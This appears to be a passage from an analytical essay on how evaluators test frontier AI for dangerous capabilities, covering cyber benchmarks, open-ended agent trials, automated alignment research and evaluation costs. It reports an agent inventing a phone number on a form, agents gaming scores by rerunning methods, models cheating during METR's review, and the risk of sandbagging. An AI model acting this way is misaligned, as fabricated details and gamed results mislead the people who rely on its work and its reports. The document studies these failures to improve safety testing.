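Showing that a model can do something is often enough for a capability evaluation, so an auditor could be a good way to find skills that need a proper test.

### Attacking real systems with no known answer

Evaluators can also make a cyber test harder by using real software with no planted flaws. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* tests models on phones, databases, web services and other systems with their usual defences in place. Each challenge specifies the system, the objective and the model's starting access, tools and budget. For example, a model may start with control of an app that has no special permissions and have to steal a file from the phone's Downloads folder. It has to work out how to do this itself, and a hidden flag confirms success.

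Since nobody has a solution, Irregular can't know how hard a challenge is before models attempt it. Irregular instead estimates the difficulty from features such as the complexity of the system, its defences, how closely security researchers have examined the code, and how many flaws an attacker will probably have to combine. It sorts the challenges into Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite, then compares these predictions with the models' results.

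Models can earn partial credit for finding a real flaw or completing part of an attack. To detect such partial progress, Irregular places markers in the system. For example, a phone's browser has no legitimate way to find out which other apps are on the phone, so Irregular installs an app with a unique name. If that name appears in the reasoning of a model attacking through the browser, the model has probably got past the browser's limits. Experts interpret unusual partial attacks, and a scoring agent can help them once its grades agree with theirs.

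Partial credit is also useful in ordinary cyber tests. Yan points out in *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* that without it, two models can both score zero even when one of them found the flaw and only failed to exploit it.

Real systems change, so Irregular records each evaluation as a dated snapshot that pins the challenges, software versions, settings and scoring rules. The difficulty can still change, because someone may publish a flaw that was unknown when the snapshot was made. Irregular therefore doesn't compare a June run of one model with a September run of another, even on the same snapshot. An evaluator who wants to measure a trend has to rerun the old model when testing the new one, which increases the cost and may be impossible if the developer has withdrawn the old model.

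The biggest drawback of using real targets is that failures are hard to interpret. A phone may have no flaw that leads to the objective, so an unsolved Elite challenge could be either extremely hard or impossible. Irregular deals with this by reading results across the whole suite, which helps if enough challenges have been solved by some model. It reports that models solved some challenges and found previously unknown flaws in several systems, but its announcement included no scores, so outsiders can't yet check its difficulty predictions. Real targets also make containment even more important.

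Evaluators can more easily build tasks they know are solvable by using known flaws. *ExploitGym* contains 898 tasks built on real vulnerabilities, in which an agent receives an input that triggers the flaw and must turn it into a working exploit. The Stanford AI Lab describes BountyBench, for which researchers wrote and verified exploits and patches for 40 bug bounties across 25 systems. A stored exploit proves that a task has a solution, and if the exploit stops working after the patch, it probably depends on the intended flaw. However, a model may have read about the flaw in training. A suite that combines known flaws with untouched systems can test both whether a model can exploit a flaw and whether it can find one.

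### Open-ended tasks in the real world

Kapoor and colleagues propose "open-world evaluations", in which an agent attempts one or a few long, messy tasks and people study its logs closely. They asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They mainly wanted to learn whether it could handle certificates, a privacy policy, compliance forms and Apple's review, and were less interested in whether it could write the app.

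The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 with the OpenClaw scaffold. The researchers did two dry runs first and spent about eight hours on the setup. The agent then took roughly 45 minutes to build a breathing-exercise app and submit it, and Apple approved it ten days later. The experiment cost about $1,000. Development and submission cost only $25 of that, and nearly all the rest went to the agent's checks on whether Apple had replied.

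People intervened five times. Four interventions were necessary because of Apple's rules or a software crash, and a conventional benchmark might have counted some of them as failures by the agent. The fifth was avoidable, because the agent had lost track of where to find login details it already had. After asking for help, it found another stored key and carried on.

The logs contained details that a pass result alone would have hidden. When filling in Apple's form, the agent made up a phone number instead of asking for one. It also cut its running cost from $35 to $3 an hour without being told to, partly by giving the status checks to sub-agents. Apple's approval was only a rough sign of quality, since the published app has a sound switch that does nothing.

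A single success shows that a task is possible, but not how reliably an agent can do it. An agent that succeeds on only 5% of attempts could still succeed on its first. Small differences in the environment also make such evaluations unsuitable for ranking models. They are useful instead as early warnings. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about their results four weeks before publishing them, because agents may soon submit apps in large numbers.

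For dangerous capabilities, evaluators would need a harmless equivalent, such as having an agent set up and run a legitimate online service for several weeks. Kapoor and colleagues told their agent about the evaluation, reasoning that success demonstrates a capability whether or not the agent knows. That is true, but an agent could still sandbag by failing on purpose. They recommend recording every intervention, publishing the logs and using a second agent to watch for problems as they happen, which might have caught the invented phone number.

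### Deciding whether to admit a machine-written task

Evaluators can combine the speed of machine-written tasks with the rigour of hand-built ones by making every draft pass the same checks before it enters a suite.

| Check | What a program can do | What an expert still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable | Run a reference solution in the real sandbox and confirm that it gets full marks | Solve the task if no reference solution exists |
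| Not already public | Search the web and code archives for the text, the flaw and the solution | Recognise a known exercise in new wording |
| Correctly graded | Score known right and wrong answers, including no answer at all | Supply unusual right answers and convincing wrong ones |
| Relevant to the threat | Suggest which step of an attack the task covers | Decide whether a real attacker would need that skill |
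| Hard for the right reason | Repair tools, clarify wording, extend the budget and add hints, then compare success rates | Read failed runs and judge what stopped the model |

One model should write the task and another should write the reference solution, because a model that writes both can carry a misunderstanding from the task into the solution. Evaluators can also ask several models for the answer without giving them access to the environment. Models that answer correctly have either seen the answer before or can guess it.

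Hints can help show why a task is hard. Suppose a target model solves a task 10% of the time. If a hint about where to find the flaw raises this to 60%, the difficulty lies mostly in finding the flaw, which is probably what the evaluators wanted to measure. If a sentence explaining the required file format has the same effect, the task was mainly testing whether the model could guess the format.

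A new test's relevance is the hardest thing to check automatically, because it depends on the threat model. In areas like biology, experts also need to do the grading, because a wrong protocol can look convincing and nobody can safely try a dangerous one.

Experts should see a task only after it has passed the automated checks. If programs reject 800 of 1,000 drafts and an expert spends half an hour on each of the rest, the review takes 100 hours, or two to three weeks of a specialist's time. Writing 200 tasks by hand would take much more work. For lower-stakes tasks, experts could review a random sample of about 60, as with transcripts, but they should review every task that could decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

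The number of admitted tasks can be misleading too. If a model writes 80 tasks by changing the details of eight templates, the suite may provide little more evidence than eight tasks would. Having several models write the tasks should help, as should a novelty filter like the one Lu and colleagues used.

### Linking the old suite to the new one

Evaluators can't directly compare scores on a new suite with earlier scores, because 30% on the harder tasks may represent more ability than 80% on the old ones. They can link the two sets of scores by running both suites on the same models, with the same scaffold and token budget, before retiring the old suite. The table gives an example with invented scores.

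| | Old suite | New suite | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 12% | 2.0 |
| Model B | 80% | 35% | 2.0 |

In the formula for ability and difficulty, the log-odds of success equal the model's ability minus the task's difficulty (a − d). If tasks within each suite are about equally hard, subtracting a model's log-odds on the new suite from its log-odds on the old one cancels its ability and leaves the difference in difficulty, here about 2.0 units. A later model that scores 70% on the new suite would therefore have scored about 95% on the old one.

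Capability thresholds need the same conversion. A threshold of 50% of tasks solved on the old suite corresponds to about 12% on the new one. An evaluator who kept the threshold at 50% would not flag a model until it reached the equivalent of 88% on the old suite.

The link adds uncertainty. With 200 independent runs behind each score in the table, the converted threshold could plausibly be from 9% to 16%, and a cautious evaluator would use the lower figure. Saturated scores make poor links because the uncertainty in a model's log-odds is more than three times as large at 98% as at 50% with the same number of runs.

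Real suites contain tasks of very different difficulty, so evaluators should fit the statistical model to results on each task instead of to average scores. They can also keep 15 or 20 old tasks in the new suite as anchors, choosing tasks that current models solve only some of the time. An anchor that suddenly becomes much easier than the others may have leaked and should no longer be used to link the two suites.

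Converting scores between the old and new suites works only if both measure roughly the same skill. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) found that models scored about 70% on tests of security knowledge but 20% to 40% in multi-step attack and defense exercises. Converting between those two kinds of test would be meaningless if models improved at one without improving at the other. If the difference in log-odds between the suites varies widely from model to model, evaluators should publish two separate series and set a new threshold directly from the threat model.

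Evaluators have to start building a replacement early for it to overlap usefully with the old test. In late 2024, most models still scored below 25% on Cybench. The top score reached 82% about a year later, so a frontier model may have scored near 50% around six months before that. Irregular had been working on FrontierCyber for six months when it announced the benchmark, and AISI took five months to prepare Zero Energy. When a suite takes this long to build, it is reasonable to start once the best score on the current one reaches about 50%.

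## Whether evaluation can keep pace with capabilities

A more capable model is harder to evaluate, but evaluators can also use it as an eliciting agent, grader or scanner, so their tools improve along with the models they test. They can also run as many copies as they want. One person who spends 40 minutes on each of 400 transcripts needs nearly seven working weeks, while 400 copies of a scanner can finish in about the time it takes to scan the longest transcript. Test runs and report drafting can also be done in parallel.

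AI agents are getting better at research work quickly but unevenly. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, agents completed an estimated 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a human two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. If evaluation work is similarly uneven, agents will be able to monitor a batch of evaluation runs long before they can build a cyber range.

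### Agents with a clear score to improve

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an Anthropic study in which agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open-weight models. The behaviours included deception, giving in to jailbreaks and making unsupported claims.

Five agents worked on each behaviour in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the earlier results, chose a training method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing how well it worked. Once a monitoring model had approved the code, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks. The score was a geometric mean of the improvements, so a method scored zero unless it improved every benchmark. Methods that damaged the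 model's general abilities were disqualified.

For each of the ten behaviours, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the behaviours. The agents overtook the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, so five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $128. Anthropic paid the researchers $150 an hour, so one researcher's full eight hours cost $1,200. These figures exclude GPU time and the labour of the people who chose and validated the benchmarks.

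This comparison favors the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, whereas the agents' result is the best of about 150 scored methods and therefore includes some luck. Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), mostly agents rerunning an unchanged method to get a higher score by luck, but none of the reported methods came from cheating. Starting the agents from a researcher's idea did not improve their results.

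### Agents with an open research question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents a harder task that had no score to optimize. The task was to answer a central question from each of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and one about detecting when a model's data have changed. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 for model fees, extra money for GPUs and full internet access. It had to write a paper good enough for a leading AI conference, and an author of the original paper graded it.

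The agents did all the engineering, including fixing crashed machines and running hundreds of experiments, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. Each agent began with sensible hypotheses, dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak experiments and settled for something less interesting. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Their own AI reviewer never accepted a draft and raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later. The agents responded by adding caveats when they should have started again.

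Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Members of the core team have also publicly doubted that runaway self-improvement is near, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced the design. However, another run with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold had most of the same problems, so the original scaffold is probably not the main explanation.

In one failure especially relevant to capability testing, an agent tried several signals for detecting changed data, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal existed. The author who graded the paper called this "a huge leap". An eliciting agent that reasoned the same way would try a few poor scaffolds and report that the target model lacks a dangerous skill.

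### How far evaluation resembles each kind of work

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes research tasks as ranging from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task has clear criteria for success, while reasonable experts may disagree about whether an answer to a fuzzy task is good.

Searching for a better scaffold is crisp if evaluators have development tasks with reliable scores. Adjusting a scanner until it matches human labels is also crisp, as is repairing a task until its stored solution passes. Agents should do well at these tasks if each attempt is quick, as in Chen's study, where agents could test an idea in half an hour. But 20 rounds of search on long cyber runs would take almost two weeks, as calculated earlier. With so few attempts, an agent has to choose its experiments well. When Kirgis and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5 to improve their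 scaffold after some pilot runs, it made sweeping changes that relied too heavily on a single result.

Designing a new test and judging whether a low score supports a safety claim are much less clearly defined tasks. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Transcript review falls in between. The AI reviewers in the Kirgis study found the serious faults but listed them among many minor ones, so a person would still have had to decide which mattered.

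Capabilities may improve faster than the ability to evaluate them. Developers can train a model on anything a machine can score, including hacking challenges, so those skills improve quickly. The judgement that evaluators need is harder to score and therefore harder to train.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* disputes that capabilities are growing as fast as METR's chart suggests. It uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the length of real research tasks AI can handle is growing much more slowly than the benchmarks imply. If that's right, evaluators have more time than a four-month doubling would give them, but the agents they rely on for messy work will also improve more slowly. The argument is less reassuring about hacking, because real hacking tasks often have a clear test of success, much like the benchmark tasks.

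Human work limits how much time agents can save, however fast they become. Suppose an evaluation takes 30 working days, and agents can do 20 days of that work 20 times faster. The evaluation then takes 11 days, and infinitely fast agents would reduce it only to 10. If the human part grew in proportion to the length of task that models can do, and that length doubled every four months, the whole evaluation would take 30 days again after a little over six months.

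### Timing people on very long tasks

To measure a time horizon, evaluators need to know how long tasks take people, so METR hired programmers and timed them (Understanding AI). In January 2026, METR (2026) increased its suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Only five of the 228 take longer than 16 hours, and none takes longer than 30. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this suite. METR (2026) also estimated that the limited choice of tasks alone often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction.

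METR has since added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer, which raises the level of capability its tests can measure. But in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues still warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

Baselines for long tasks are expensive. At $150 an hour, one attempt at a 16-hour task costs $2,400, so having three people attempt each of 20 such tasks costs $144,000. If horizons double every four months, the equivalent tasks a year later take 128 hours, and the same exercise costs about $1.15 million. Hiring more people doesn't shorten any one person's attempt. Once a task takes a person four months, the horizon will double before anyone finishes the first baseline. At that rate, a horizon of 16 working hours will grow to four months of work in less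 than two years.

Evaluators could use rough estimates of human time instead, and to some extent they already do. METR's original analysis used the average time of the people who succeeded at a task, or an estimate if nobody had. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons with more realistic uncertainty. Taking failed human attempts into account raised them by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

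The trend is therefore more trustworthy than any single horizon. The trend is good enough for deciding how often to test, but decisions about a capability threshold depend on the horizon itself. Even the trend could be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger programmers, a bias that ErnestScribbler couldn't check without more data.

Human time is also an uneven measure of how hard a task is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses 228 METR tasks and 26 AI systems and finds that difficulty for AI barely increases between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Difficulty could level off again among tasks that take weeks, and a model that reached that range would then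 seem to improve very suddenly. Evaluators can't find out whether it does without reliable human times for such tasks.

### Waiting for a laboratory trial

Delays are harder to shorten in biology, because the best evidence comes from watching people work in a laboratory. In mid-2025, researchers ran a randomised trial with 153 novices to test whether language models helped them with laboratory tasks. On the main measure, 5.2% of participants with access to a model succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those without. The results appeared in February 2026, after developers had released newer models.

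With groups of about equal size, those percentages correspond to four successes and five. The 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly 9 percentage points worse with a model to 6 points better. The trial found no sign of a benefit, but the interval includes the possibility that the models nearly doubled the novices' chances. An 80% chance of detecting a true doubling from 6.6% would require about 630 people, four times as many as took part.

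Agents could help to design such a trial, analyse its data and draft the paper, but they can't make cells grow faster or find several hundred novices to take part. Evaluators can instead give each new model a written test of laboratory knowledge and run an occasional trial to check whether the written scores predict what people achieve in the lab. A single trial gives them very little data for this check, especially as its participants used models from mid-2025. A newer model might explain a failed experiment much better and still not help someone with poor technique.

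### Threat models, access and decisions

Agents can suggest threat models, but someone with knowledge of real attackers has to judge them, and much of that knowledge is secret. A team also can't test for a danger it hasn't imagined. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of a language model trained partly on genomic data, which might identify biological threats that human experts miss. Agents may help by suggesting such possibilities, but a longer list of threats could lengthen the evaluation when few experts are available to review it.

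Outside evaluators also depend on developers for access. In its 2025 assessment of GPT-5, METR used AI to review the model's reasoning, which detected many cases of cheating. METR also relied on OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist", which made it more confident that the measurements weren't misleading, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). METR couldn't have obtained those answers by automating more of its own work.

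METR got much deeper access for its investigation of how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. The work took 11 weeks, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, and Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October. METR estimated that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions about risk. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers.

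OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. On recent trends, models' time horizons double in four months, so the reports may describe models that the company has already replaced.

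Safeguards can restrict access too. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, on their research questions because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research.

Decisions remain slow even when the evidence is available. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's Ajeya Cotra read the Anthropic report and thought the company had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy. Anthropic's own statements that month, described in the section on scheduling, supported different conclusions. The disagreement is mostly about what the threshold means and which models it covers, questions that more test runs wouldn't settle.

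### What a year of progress does to the cost of a run

Machine labour has to be affordable as well as fast. If the time horizon doubles every four months, tasks at the frontier become eight times as long in a year. AISI's power law says that the tokens needed grow as task time to the power of 0.7 to 1.0, so a run at the frontier needs between

8^0.7 ≈ 4.3 and 8^1.0 = 8

times as many tokens after a year. The result depends heavily on the doubling time. The middle row of the table is the case just described, and the last row uses the 45 days found for narrow cyber tasks with large budgets.

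| Doubling time | Growth in task length per year | Growth in tokens (exponent 0.7) | Growth in tokens (exponent 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 2.1 times | 2.8 times |
| 4 months | 8 times | 4.3 times | 8 times |
| 45 days | about 280 times | about 50 times | about 280 times |

At a constant price per token, the $10 cyber run from the section on compute would cost $43 to $80 a year later, and the $4,000 round would cost $17,000 to $32,000, which a large developer could easily pay. After a second year of the same growth, the round would cost $74,000 to $256,000. The upper figure in each range assumes a four-month doubling time.

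Prices have been falling, but evaluators of frontier models don't get the full benefit. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that the price of reaching a given level of benchmark performance fell by a factor of roughly five to ten each year. If evaluators got all of that reduction, it would offset most or all of the growth in tokens, and a run at the frontier would cost between 0.4 and 1.6 times as much as a year earlier. But the paper also found that running frontier models on benchmarks became more expensive. A fixed level of performance gets cheaper mainly because newer, cheaper models can reach it, while an evaluator of the latest model has to pay for that model on longer tasks.

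Falling prices help with graders and scanners, because models with last year's abilities are often good enough for those jobs. An evaluator could therefore spend less on grading and scanning each token and more on generating it. Agents that elicit capabilities cost more, since evaluators want the best ones. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher's use of coding agents cost $2,400 a day in October 2026, up 62% in a month. That is twice what eight hours of a researcher's time costs at Anthropic's rate of $150 an hour, so an evaluation budget that assumes $4 an hour may be too low.

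If models kept producing tokens at the same speed, a 15.4-hour run would also grow to between 2.8 and 5.1 days after a year of four-month doublings. Parallel machines can't shorten a single run, but better models may work faster. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy was less than half as long as its predecessor's.

### Proposals for dealing with the gap

Some researchers would automate safety work as quickly as possible, because AI is already speeding up capability research and safety research done by hand falls further behind each month. Chen and colleagues think automated work on well-understood alignment failures may be practical soon. In an experiment closer to real development, they had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early checkpoint of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the checkpoint's score on an alignment audit to 65%, compared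 with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

Bowkis and colleagues at AISI warn that automated research could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if no agent intends sabotage. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the remaining errors tend to be those that reviewers are least likely to notice. Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model what is being tested. And since many agents share the same weights and training data, they can make the same mistakes, so many reports that agree may be little more reliable than one.

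Chen and colleagues respond to this worry by limiting agents to problems where benchmarks fixed in advance determine whether a method works. This limit is sensible, and evaluators could apply it to elicitation, but choosing the benchmarks and replacing them as models improve would still require human judgement. Chen and colleagues also expect automated alignment work to slow down on harder failures, which may appear only after days of agentic work and need many long runs to observe.

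Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubt that any amount of testing can rule out a catastrophe, partly because a low score doesn't prove that a model lacks a capability. Developers hope to see weaker "precursor" skills before dangerous ones, but evaluators may test too rarely and miss the warning period, or the dangerous skill may appear at the same time as its precursor, leaving no warning period. Frequent automated tests would help a great deal with the first problem but not the second.

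The best reply is Redwood Research's argument that, for misuse, evaluators only need to be better than attackers at eliciting a model's capabilities. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this is possible in principle if attackers can't get the model's weights. Automated search reduces the effort it takes. The argument is much weaker when the danger comes from the model itself, partly because people can't write training demonstrations of a skill they don't have.

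A different response is to slow development until testing catches up. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a voluntary global slowdown, and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. Thezvi argues that the labs could stop, or that others could stop them. Under the delay formula from the section on scheduling, a slowdown that raised the doubling time from four months to eight would reduce the growth that evaluators could miss during a seven-month wait from 3.4 times to 1.8 times.

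A company that slows down alone gives its competitors time to overtake it, and one that claims to have slowed down could keep improving models that outsiders never see. Supporters can answer that companies should coordinate the slowdown and that embedded evaluators should check it, which makes the terms of the evaluators' access matter a great deal. Supporters also need to say when the slowdown would end. If tests can never rule out a dangerous capability, waiting for testing to catch up could mean waiting forever. A workable condition might be that a developer completes a deep evaluation of each internal model before training the next one. Even this would help only if evaluators could keep working in the meantime, unlike in the summer of 2026, when AISI had to halt its own riskiest tests.

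Developers can also assume that a model is dangerous and rely on safeguards, as OpenAI did when it limited access to Astra's full cyber capabilities. They then don't have to show that the model lacks dangerous capabilities, which is the hardest claim to support. OpenAI's first embedded assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use.

Safeguards can fail, however, and a thief who copies the weights can remove them. Barnett and Thiergart cite experts who believe that determined states could already steal frontier models. An advantage of this approach is that safeguards are easier to test automatically than most capabilities, since an agent can try thousands of jailbreaks and a program can often tell whether one has worked. But attackers may find jailbreaks that the agent missed, just as a model may have capabilities that an evaluation missed. Developers also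 need capability tests to decide how strong the safeguards should be, since a filter that is adequate for a model that can help with one step of an attack may be far too weak for one that can carry out the whole attack.
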